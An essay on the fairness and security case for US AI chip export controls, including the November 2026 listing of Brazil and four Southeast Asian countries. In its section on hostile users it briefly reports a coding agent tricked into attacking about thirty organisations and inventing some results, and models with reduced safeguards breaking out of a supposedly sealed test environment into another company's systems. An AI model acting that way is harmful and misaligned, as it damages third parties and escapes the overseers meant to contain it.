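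Morgenthau's argument is strong when a state's survival is at stake, but much weaker when applied to Brazil. The principle about dangerous capabilities allows for the first case, since no government has to arm a state that threatens it.

Realists also have a practical reason to ask what would happen if other states copied their rule. China modeled its controls on foreign-made goods after the American ones, and within weeks Washington delayed one of its own rules. China might have adopted such controls without an American example, but Washington could then have rallied other countries against them more easily, because it would never have claimed the same power itself.

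A realist can answer that this episode was about leverage, not fairness. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while China kept its minerals flowing. Leverage probably explains why China obtained concessions, but the episode also shows the limits of substituting prudence for the test. China could make Washington consider the reversed roles because American industry badly needed its minerals. Malaysia and Thailand have much less leverage, so a United States guided only by prudence would have little reason to ask whether it would accept the rule it applies to them if it were in their place.

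## Which differences between states may a rule rely on?

A fair rule against arming dangerous users needs a way to recognise them. A government that licenses chips rarely knows what a particular buyer will do, so it judges by what it can observe, such as the buyer's country, that country's record or the quality of its customs service. Some of these differences are morally relevant, meaning they give a good reason to treat two states differently.

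Which differences are relevant depends on the good being distributed. In the *Politics*, Aristotle said that the best flutes should go to the best players, not to the richest or best-born, because flutes are for playing. The stated purpose of American chip controls is to prevent dangerous use, so wealth, culture and friendship with Washington are relevant only as far as they make dangerous use more or less likely.

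Governments and commentators propose distinguishing between states by status, conduct or capacity. Status is what a state is, such as an ally, a democracy or the home of the companies that built the technology. Conduct is what it has done, including waging wars, abusing its own people and diverting chips. Capacity is what it can do, such as guard a data centre or catch smugglers. Need is separate, because a country's need for medical AI is a reason to supply it with chips but not evidence that the chips won't be diverted.

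Four questions help to separate good criteria from bad ones. Does the difference between states correspond to a difference in risk? Can the state seeking access change it, and so have a reason to improve? Does the controlling state apply the criterion to friends and rivals alike? Would a more precise measure stop the dangerous buyers while restricting fewer of the others? A criterion needn't do well on all four. For example, a country can't move away from a smuggling route, but its location may still justify closer checks.

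| Difference | Does it track the risk? | Can the state change it? | Do controlling states apply it alike? | More precise measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Partly: an ally rarely attacks, but its companies can smuggle | Only if the other side agrees | Not in January 2025 | The ally's enforcement record |
| Regime type | Partly for war and repression, weakly for smuggling | Slowly, and often against the rulers' will | Rarely | How the government behaves |
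| Having built the technology | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Aggression and human-rights abuses | Yes, for misuse by the government | Yes | Rarely, since allies get more patience | A ban on sales to the army and police |
| Past diversion | Yes, where the cases are known | Yes | Doubtful | Listing the companies involved |
| Secure data centres | Yes, for theft | Yes, with money | Possible with a common standard | Inspecting the particular site |
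| Enforcement | Yes | Yes, with money and time | Possible with a common standard | Spot checks on delivered chips |

Having built the technology may support a claim to own it, but doesn't help predict how a buyer will use it. Even past diversion, which seems the best evidence, is hard to measure, because the number of known cases depends on how hard anyone has looked. A country whose police raid suspicious traders will have more cases on record than a neighbour that leaves them alone. The controlling state would also give governments a reason to stop looking if it punished their countries for known cases.

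Unlike bad conduct, a lack of capacity doesn't imply that a state has done anything wrong. A laboratory with a broken freezer shouldn't receive dangerous samples, but it isn't necessarily to blame, and it can expect to receive them once the freezer works. Capacity also depends on money, so even a neutral standard for data centres would exclude many poor countries. Their need is a reason to help them meet the standard, but it gives little reason to lower it.

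### Decent peoples and outlaw states

Rawls separated acceptable from unacceptable states largely by their conduct. In *The Law of Peoples*, he called a state an outlaw if it refused to comply with reasonable international principles, for instance by waging war to advance its interests or by violating its own people's human rights. He thought other states could refuse outlaws economic help and keep them out of cooperative arrangements.

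Unlike a liberal people, a "decent" people in Rawls's sense need not be democratic. It must have no aggressive aims, respect basic human rights such as freedom from slavery, and consult the groups that make up its society. Rawls's example was Kazanistan, an invented Muslim country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and takes dissent seriously. He held that liberal peoples should treat such a country as an equal, and he even opposed subsidies meant to reward it for becoming more liberal. Giving countries easier access to chips because they hold elections would be much like such a subsidy.

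Rawls's account justifies refusing chips to a government that would use them to attack its neighbours or persecute its citizens. It offers little support for the November 2026 licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Washington didn't accuse any of these governments of aggression. It was concerned that companies there pass chips on, which is an enforcement problem.

China is harder to classify. An American official could point to the mass detention of Uyghurs and the threats against Taiwan, and a Chinese official could answer with the invasion of Iraq. Rawls left such judgments to the well-ordered peoples, with no neutral court, so a powerful state could call another state an outlaw just because it is a rival. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan criticizes Rawls for tolerating decent but undemocratic societies, which he says fails the dissenters inside them. For rules on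 access to chips, his criticism is a reason to check how a government treats dissenters, since the type of regime is only a rough guide to that.

### Favouring democracies

The best-known argument for trusting democracies is based on their record in war. Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that secure liberal states had not fought one another, although they had often fought other states. If that pattern holds, democracies have less to fear from each other's AI, but non-democracies have no comparable assurance.

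Another argument is that courts, newspapers and opposition parties can expose misuse. Police who illegally used face recognition on protesters would find it harder to keep this secret in Norway than in Belarus. Free elections also give a government some reason to stop when its citizens object. These are good reasons to expect less domestic repression, including less misuse of surveillance systems.

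Rawls accepted much of the argument that democracies do not go to war with each other, but he noted that the United States had helped to overthrow elected governments, including those of Mossadegh in Iran, Arbenz in Guatemala and Allende in Chile. None of these interventions was a war between democracies, and secrecy helped American officials to avoid public opposition. Cyberattacks are also easy to hide, so the record of open wars may be a poor guide to them.

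A regime may also change after it qualifies. A government could buy chips and dismantle its courts three years later, while the chips are still running. Outside observers also disagree about how to classify regimes. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has described India as an "electoral autocracy" since its 2021 report, a label that the Indian government rejects. If access to chips depended on that label, both India and the exporting country would have an interest in disputing how regimes are classified.

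Regime type is an even weaker guide to diversion. A smuggler can set up a company in a democracy, and an efficient authoritarian state may be better at catching smugglers. A rule based on regime type also punishes people for rulers they didn't choose, including dissident engineers who may have a better use for computing power than anyone in their government.

Even though the United States is a democracy, a lead in frontier AI should come with outside checks on how it treats other countries. Its courts and press make abuse easier to discover, and its voters can punish a president for spying on them, but foreigners can't. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed mass surveillance of Americans and foreigners in 2013, Congress restricted the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, while foreigners abroad gained much weaker protection.

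### The eighteen favoured allies

The clearest attempt to sort countries by trustworthiness was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which let eighteen countries buy advanced chips almost freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security described easier exports to "destinations that do not raise national security or foreign policy concerns". A government outside the group couldn't tell from this description which concern applied to it. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg instead described the aim as access for companies and destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures. A state can show that it is willing, so on that description the group should have been open to new members.

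No single kind of status explains the list. It included Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States, but left out Portugal, a founding member of NATO. Only 12 of the other 31 NATO members and 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were on it. Several favoured countries, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, are important to the chip supply chain. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that chips are safer in Ireland than in Portugal.

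The European Commission objected in January 2025 that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division also cut across the EU's single market, in which servers can be shipped from Germany to Poland without customs checks. A German company could have bought chips almost freely for a data centre in Leipzig, but a data centre in Wrocław would have come under Poland's cap.

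The Carnegie Endowment's analysts likewise thought that Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and much of Eastern Europe posed little risk of smuggling or poor governance. They recommended adding these countries, and the rest of the EU, to the favoured group. A middle-group country could negotiate a larger cap, but the analysts criticised the lack of any stated path into the favoured group.

Their remedy was less fair than their diagnosis. They advised Washington to announce that countries could be promoted but not to specify the necessary reforms, because vagueness would preserve its bargaining power. A country could then build data centres and train its customs officers, yet still be denied promotion because Washington wanted lower tariffs. This may be good bargaining, but if a state wants its criteria to count as safety standards, it has to let other states meet them.

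India also objected, according to Carnegie's analysts. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI for India's software industry association, argued in a piece for the research group ORF America that the restrictions treated about 150 countries as suspect. He rejected some commentators' suggestion that these countries were all less aligned with American interests and had closer ties to American adversaries. India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and in 2018 Washington moved it into a favoured group for exports of many other sensitive goods.

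India's membership of the Quad shows that it has common interests with the United States, but not that its inspectors catch smugglers. Shekhar's better argument was that Washington should use "evidence rather than speculation" to identify countries that help China evade the controls on it. He found those controls understandable and would have accepted extending them to countries identified this way. He then weakened this principle by suggesting that Washington could also trade chips for lower tariffs or less reliance on Chinese imports, neither of which makes a data centre safer.

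The American rules now in force also sort some companies by country. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Taiwanese designers can qualify as "authorized", but Israeli designers can't because, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out, Israel is in neither of the necessary country groups. An Israeli company that already has "approved" status can carry on, which shows that the Bureau can judge designers individually.

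### Why these five countries?

In November 2026, the United States added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its licence requirement for advanced chips. Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) quotes a text that cites concerns about diversion, meaning that controlled computing equipment was reaching countries of concern without authorisation. A licence requirement based on diversion would rest on conduct and enforcement, which are better grounds than alliance or regime type.

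The public evidence is strongest for Southeast Asia. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the previous two years had passed through the region. The best-known company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Renting computing power to Chinese companies was apparently lawful for most of those two years, so some of the cases Hendrichs counted may have been legal.

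The case for checking Brazil more closely rests mainly on a forecast. In May 2025 Carnegie's analysts noted that Washington had restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, after which smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. They expected further controls to shift it again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. A government that waited for smuggling to appear in Brazil would always act too late, so a forecast can be a fair reason for closer checks. But the same forecast included India, which Washington left off the list. Unless the Bureau has evidence that distinguishes the two countries, it has applied the criterion unevenly.

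The treatment of the United Arab Emirates raises a similar doubt. Carnegie's analysts counted the Emirates among the countries Washington had restricted because of a high risk of diversion. A&O Shearman reports that licence applications for the Emirates now have a presumption of approval under the November rule, and Holland & Knight adds that some preapproved entities there need no licence. Singapore gets neither advantage. The Emirates may have earned this treatment by accepting strict safeguards, and Washington could then offer Singapore the same terms. But if they earned it through investment or diplomacy, the difference has little to do with the risk of chips being diverted to China.

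### The figures on Singapore

Two figures often appear in arguments about Singapore. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a compilation of news reports, the country accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. The smaller figure goes back to February 2025, when the minister Tan See Leng told Singapore's parliament that physical deliveries to the country made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's overall revenue. If both figures are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, the proportion of Singapore's purchases that stayed there was at most:

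1 ÷ 22 ≈ 4.5 per cent

The 22 per cent reflects where Nvidia sent its bills, and large companies often buy through an office in Singapore for data centres elsewhere, so the gap doesn't show that the other 95 per cent went to China. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. But the gap does show that companies in Singapore arrange a very large trade in chips that its customs officers never see, which is a reason to check those companies' records.

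A licence requirement for chips going to Singapore is an odd response to that gap. The new requirement wouldn't normally apply when a Singaporean company pays for servers that a Taiwanese factory ships straight to a country on none of the lists, because the servers never enter Singapore. It does apply to a Singaporean hospital that wants chips for its own building. Wong said his government could cope with the effect on transshipment and was more worried about the chips that local companies and data centres use, which are also the chips his government claims to track.

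### How the governments answered

In response to the listing, Wong said that American officials could check how companies in Singapore use their chips, although Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore's police and customs had started their own investigation of Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, and Singapore cooperated with an American inspection at Megaspeed that June.

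On 17 November 2026, the day after the announcement, Singapore's digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. Both acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation", according to the Singaporean ministry's statement. Yet cooperation with the Bureau is one of the two main factors it promised to weigh in licence decisions for the five countries. If Kessler meant what he said, a lack of cooperation can't be the reason Singapore was listed. Singapore also complains that the United States didn't return its help. In Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*, its Ministry of Home Affairs says that the American Justice Department and FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests.

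Malaysia accepted the rule but disputed the evidence. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally, and asked for names and shipping documents. His government didn't dismiss the suspicion, since it was investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian unit at the time. His request was still reasonable, because a government can't prosecute smugglers without knowing who they are.

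On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies that make chips in Malaysia, but would not extend them to investors from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports his reasoning that Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its semiconductor industry. The conditions he described concern where chips made in Malaysia may go, not licences for chips arriving there. His answer still shows a listed country accepting some American conditions to keep investment while refusing to choose a side.

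Brazil's government, which has considered contesting the rule, reacted more calmly. Officials told Folha de Pernambuco that American control of chip production gives Washington great influence over the market, and that they no longer feared a shortage of AI chips. These views may explain their calm, but they don't mean the officials agree that Brazil belongs on the list.

### American companies in the same countries

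To test the exemption for US-headquartered companies, suppose that Amazon and a Malaysian telecoms company build identical data centres on the same street in Johor. They hire guards from the same firm and import the same chips through the same customs post. Amazon's supplier has to send a monthly report, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to obtain a licence.

The location of a company's headquarters does affect one risk, that the company will sell its chips to a smuggler. American prosecutors can charge Amazon's executives, and courts can seize its assets, so its owners have strong reasons not to make such a sale. Ownership matters less if a guard or technician steals the chips, because the Malaysian police would have to investigate whoever owns the data centre. Ownership also doesn't show whether a customer who rents the chips has hidden Chinese owners, so the separate rule on renting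 covers American data centres too.

The exemption is harder to defend on whether Washington applies it evenly. A Japanese company can buy advanced chips for Osaka without a licence but needs one for Johor, whereas an American company needs none in either place. Any danger in Johor doesn't explain the difference, since the American company faces it too, and neither does distrust of the owner, since Washington already trusts the Japanese company in Japan. The Malaysian company can escape the requirement only by selling itself to an American parent or moving its headquarters to the United States.

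Hendrichs expects the rule to affect those who want to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects, more than those who rent from an American cloud company. The exemption therefore gives customers in Singapore a reason to choose Microsoft over a local rival even when the rival is equally secure.

Washington could get the security benefit more precisely by extending the exemption to any company, whatever its nationality, that reports its chips every month, admits inspectors and accepts the authority of American courts. It could also require a large deposit, forfeited if chips disappeared. A similar scheme, the Data Center Validated End User Authorization, let the Bureau approve particular data centres in advance, but Holland & Knight note that the rule that added the five countries abolished it. The Bureau may have had reasons to think the scheme worked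 badly, but it then needs to explain why preapproval remains suitable for the Emirates.

### Innocent buyers and the cost of checking them

Every country list affects buyers who have done nothing wrong, such as a Thai university that has never resold a chip. Hendrichs expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says "the financing waits" when a company can't tell its bank when the chips will arrive.

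The defence of such lists is that rules have to generalise. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that a generalisation can be fair to use even though it is wrong about some people, as when airlines retire all pilots at a fixed age. An invented example shows how this could apply to chips. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 orders ends in diversion in an ordinary country and 10 in 1,000 in a listed one. An inspection correctly flags 80 per cent of the diverters but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest buyers. For 1,000 orders in each country, the share of flagged buyers who are really diverters is:

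Listed country: 8 ÷ (8 + 49.5) ≈ 14 per cent

Ordinary country: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 49.95) ≈ 1.6 per cent

It makes sense for a Bureau with few inspectors to send them to the listed country, where an inspection is ten times as likely to find a diverter. But 990 of the 1,000 buyers there are honest, and even a flagged buyer is probably innocent. The figures therefore support looking more closely at orders from the listed country, but not refusing an order merely because it comes from there.

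Benjamin Eidelson, who writes on the ethics of discrimination, holds that treating people as individuals requires giving proper weight to evidence of how they have used their own freedom, but still allows the use of statistics. The Thai university's record of keeping its chips is such evidence. On his view, the Bureau may start from the country's average, but it treats the university unjustly if it never considers that record.

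Some existing measures are more individual and don't restrict the Thai university. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes one action in which the Bureau added 46 companies and other entities to its blacklist, including two in Malaysia and one in Singapore, for reasons such as diverting goods to Russia and misleading inspectors. The Bureau can also notify a supplier that particular items carry an unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review. The older licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-owned companies, which the Bureau restated in May 2026 according to Quartz (2026), also depends on who the buyer is, not where it operates.

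But smugglers can get round them. A blacklisted company can reopen under a new name, and a Chinese buyer can hide behind a local owner. Carnegie's analysts warned that under the Diffusion Rule a buyer could have set up several shell companies and ordered up to the licence-free limit through each. Physical inspections can fail too. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes an American indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that the real servers could go to China unnoticed.

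Checking individual buyers is also slow. The Biden administration needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, according to Carnegie's analysts, who doubted that the Commerce and State Departments could handle thousands of licences. A country list at least limits the number of buyers officials have to examine.

The reply is a good objection to examining every buyer in the world, but a weaker defence of the November list. The Bureau promised to review applications from the five countries case by case, so it still has to examine the Thai university, and a shell company that can fool an inspector can probably fool a licensing officer. Smugglers can also see from the list which countries to avoid, and Carnegie's analysts expected them to move to others. The list makes sense as a way to send inspectors where they are most useful, provided that honest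 buyers can pass quickly and don't have to prove themselves again with every order. The Bureau may have too few staff for that, but this is no evidence against the university, and the Bureau can hire more people or charge large applicants a fee.

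## Does the security argument justify exclusion?

A Thai university that waits months for a licence because someone else might smuggle chips can reasonably ask what danger the wait prevents. The usual answer is security, which rests on four claims: frontier AI is dangerous in hostile hands, exclusion reduces the danger, the harm to everyone else is proportionate to that reduction, and no milder measure would do nearly as well. German and Canadian judges apply a similar test when a government restricts a constitutional right. The security exception in world trade law is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require the last two claims.

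Each step of the security argument has to be true of the particular rule in dispute. There are good reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army. Those reasons justify a licence requirement for a Malaysian telecoms company only if the requirement keeps chips from that army, places no greater burden on Malaysians than the protection is worth, and achieves something that inspections wouldn't.

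### What hostile users could do

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, lists the dangers that concern the US government: more effective weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), cyber-espionage, targeted cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

Public evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, which testers can safely stage on simulated networks. The clearest real case came in 2025, when a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them.

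Such attacks are also becoming cheap. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on that network to completing more than half of the attack.

The danger is real, but chip controls address only part of it. The group in the 2025 case used an American company's model, so no chip rule would have stopped it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords. Trusted users can also cause harm by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was sealed, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

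### How far the controls have slowed China

Chip controls could slow a rival's chip production, model development or sales abroad, and the evidence differs for each. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that restrictions on chipmaking tools have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chip production. Chinese cloud companies, which lack competitive hardware, have built little AI infrastructure abroad. The restrictions on chips have not stopped Chinese developers from producing highly competitive models, but they may make it harder to serve those models to many users.

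The difference in chip production is very large. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites estimates for 2026 of 6.89 million chips for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, all converted into equivalents of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output as a share of the American figure is then:

62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 0.9 per cent

160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 2.3 per cent

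Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 per cent in 2025, up from below 10 per cent in 2020. China may supply a growing share of its own chips and still have far fewer of them than the United States. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

The shortage's effect on Chinese models is harder to determine. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese companies' lack of computing power to American controls, but also to weaker Chinese chips and much less capital. The companies have responded with more efficient designs, such as mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each piece of text, so a very large model needs less computing power to run.

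Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes too far in inferring from such methods that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. American companies can also adopt an efficient design, especially one that a Chinese company has published, and apply it to many more chips. Efficiency lets a follower do more with the chips it has, but it closes the gap with the leader only if the leader fails to copy the design or gains less from it.

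Chinese developers have also had access to more American chips than export controls were meant to allow. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 62,500 chips. Renting chips in data centres abroad may have given Chinese developers even more access. The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* cites analysts who link 30 to 45 per cent of Malaysia's data-centre capacity to Chinese demand, though it warns that there is little public data.

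The most telling case is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained it on servers in Thailand with GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. If so, the controls had a large gap, and Kimi K3 is poor evidence that China can do without American chips.

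This weakens the common argument that Chinese success proves the controls are useless. It also means nobody has yet seen how the controls work without the loophole. The rule on renting took effect only in November 2026, and Fedasiuk himself expects its effect to depend on enforcement.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure a model's lag by finding the earlier frontier model that performed about as well and counting the months between their release dates. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and anyone can download them, so the lag roughly indicates both how far China is behind and how soon an attacker anywhere could have today's best capabilities.

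In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. They used an index that combines many tests, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. The study covered only cyberattacks. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. It also tested whether they could carry out a long attack on simulated company networks without help.

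| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 5 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber tests of open models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

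AISI treats the result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. It also cautioned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

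AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. The first test used 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how close a model came to exploiting each one. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

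The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times.

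CAISI calls these results preliminary. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from the browser test alone. The simulated network also had no defenders, set off no alarms and was deliberately built with a way through.

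One success in ten is more serious than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If the attempts were independent and nobody noticed them, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

On a well-defended network, the early failures would probably alert someone, so the figure applies mainly to organisations that don't monitor their systems. There are many such organisations, and attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on its network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

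The true lag could be longer than these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's figure, four months would become nearly eight. The analysis also notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

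None of these figures measures what the controls have achieved. For that, one would need to know how far behind Chinese developers would be without controls:

delay due to controls = lag with controls − lag without them

If Chinese developers would trail by two months even without the controls, because they have less money, then the controls account for two of Epoch's four months. If China would otherwise be level, the controls account for all four months, and if it would be ahead, they account for more. The lag may also depend on something other than chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, as a possible explanation of Kimi K3's results. A developer that uses this method needs access to American models, and its own models will tend to be weakest where the American ones refuse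 to answer.

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. How much it is worth depends on what they do with it, as an invented example shows. A new American model finds a flaw in software that 10,000 hospitals and water companies use. Without export controls, attackers would have a comparable model after two months, and with them after five. Defenders repair 1,500 systems a month. When the attackers catch up, the number still exposed is:

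Without controls: 10,000 − 2 × 1,500 = 7,000

With controls: 10,000 − 5 × 1,500 = 2,500

The three extra months protect 4,500 organisations. If nobody repairs anything, all 10,000 are exposed with or without the delay, and the attacks start three months later. That delay has some value, but much less than a repair. If defenders have too few engineers and repair only 300 systems a month, the delay protects 900. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that this is close to the real situation, with AI already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In that case, adding engineers might help more than extending the delay.

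The months also help only people who learn about the flaw, so exclusion on security grounds is much easier to justify to Indonesia if the controlling state shares the repairs with it.

A steady lag doesn't give defenders a growing lead, either. If attackers are always five months behind, defenders get five months for each new generation of models, and have to use them each time.

### Time to make AI safe, or a faster race

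Some defenders of the controls want time for safety work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that keeping chips and chipmaking tools from autocracies would let democracies develop powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead. Safety research is slow, and a developer with a rival close behind has a strong reason to skip it. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely but not an objection to it.

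The lead-time argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. The main obstacle may be competition among American companies. If Anthropic stopped for four months to fix a problem, it might still be ahead of Moonshot, but OpenAI and Google would probably have overtaken it within weeks. Amodei answers that democracies can put their own companies under common rules. That would solve the problem, but it requires a law that binds American developers, and restricting Malaysia's access to chips doesn't create one. Nor does a lead by itself make developers careful, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened while American models were clearly ahead of Chinese ones on cyber tasks.

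Critics reply that exclusion speeds up the race. A country that can't buy chips has to build its own chip industry, and it will see the competition as a struggle for survival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where teams can save time by neglecting safety. In their model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, meaning how much each minds losing to another. Exclusion could lower the risk by leaving the follower too far behind to threaten the leader, or raise it by increasing the enmity.

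The evidence from China partly supports the critics. Chinese self-sufficiency rose sharply while the controls were in force, and in January 2026, according to Eye on China, Beijing told its customs agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200 chip. But Beijing had set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls, so the controls have at most accelerated an existing effort.

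In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei also suggested that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, because AI systems may help to build better AI systems. This fits badly with the promise of a careful pause. A Chinese official who reads both arguments has little reason to believe that the Americans will use their lead only for safety research. He has good reason to fear permanent inferiority, and that fear drives a race. The United States could respond by committing publicly to particular tests and delays and letting outsiders check them.

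The lead-time argument does not apply directly to most excluded states. Brazil and Thailand, for example, have no developer that could overtake Anthropic if Anthropic slowed down. The argument applies to them only because a Chinese developer might obtain chips or computing power there.

### What the controls cost bystanders

The best available figure for the cost to a bystander comes from the Malaysian bank CIMB, which estimates that the November rule could lower Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* explains that this is CIMB's worst case, in which data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity they are building. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

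Malaysia's yearly output is about 2 trillion ringgit, so the loss would be roughly:

0.0019 × 2,000 billion = 3.8 billion ringgit

That is a little over US$900 million, or about $27 for each Malaysian, which is noticeable but far from disastrous. The outcome could be worse than CIMB's worst case, though. If a third of Malaysia's capacity really depends on Chinese customers and Washington refused most licences to serve them, the losses would last well beyond 2027.

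Other analysts expect a slowdown. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports a DBS estimate that the five listed countries have 7 to 9 per cent of the world's operating data-centre capacity. Foo Zhiwei of Macquarie Capital predicted a "slowdown, not a halt", while a lawyer at White & Case thought some projects might not get licences at all. Banks including Citigroup and Standard Chartered are asking borrowers to say who uses their chips, so an honest company may face a second investigation when it applies for a loan.

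Averages can obscure how unevenly the US chip curbs affect Malaysian firms and workers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* cites analysts at two Malaysian investment banks who expect builders to do well, since they work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Operators with Chinese customers face uncertain supplies and higher compliance costs. Their staff are affected too. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, a project manager who had recently left a China-linked computing company in Johor said he might now need to change industries.

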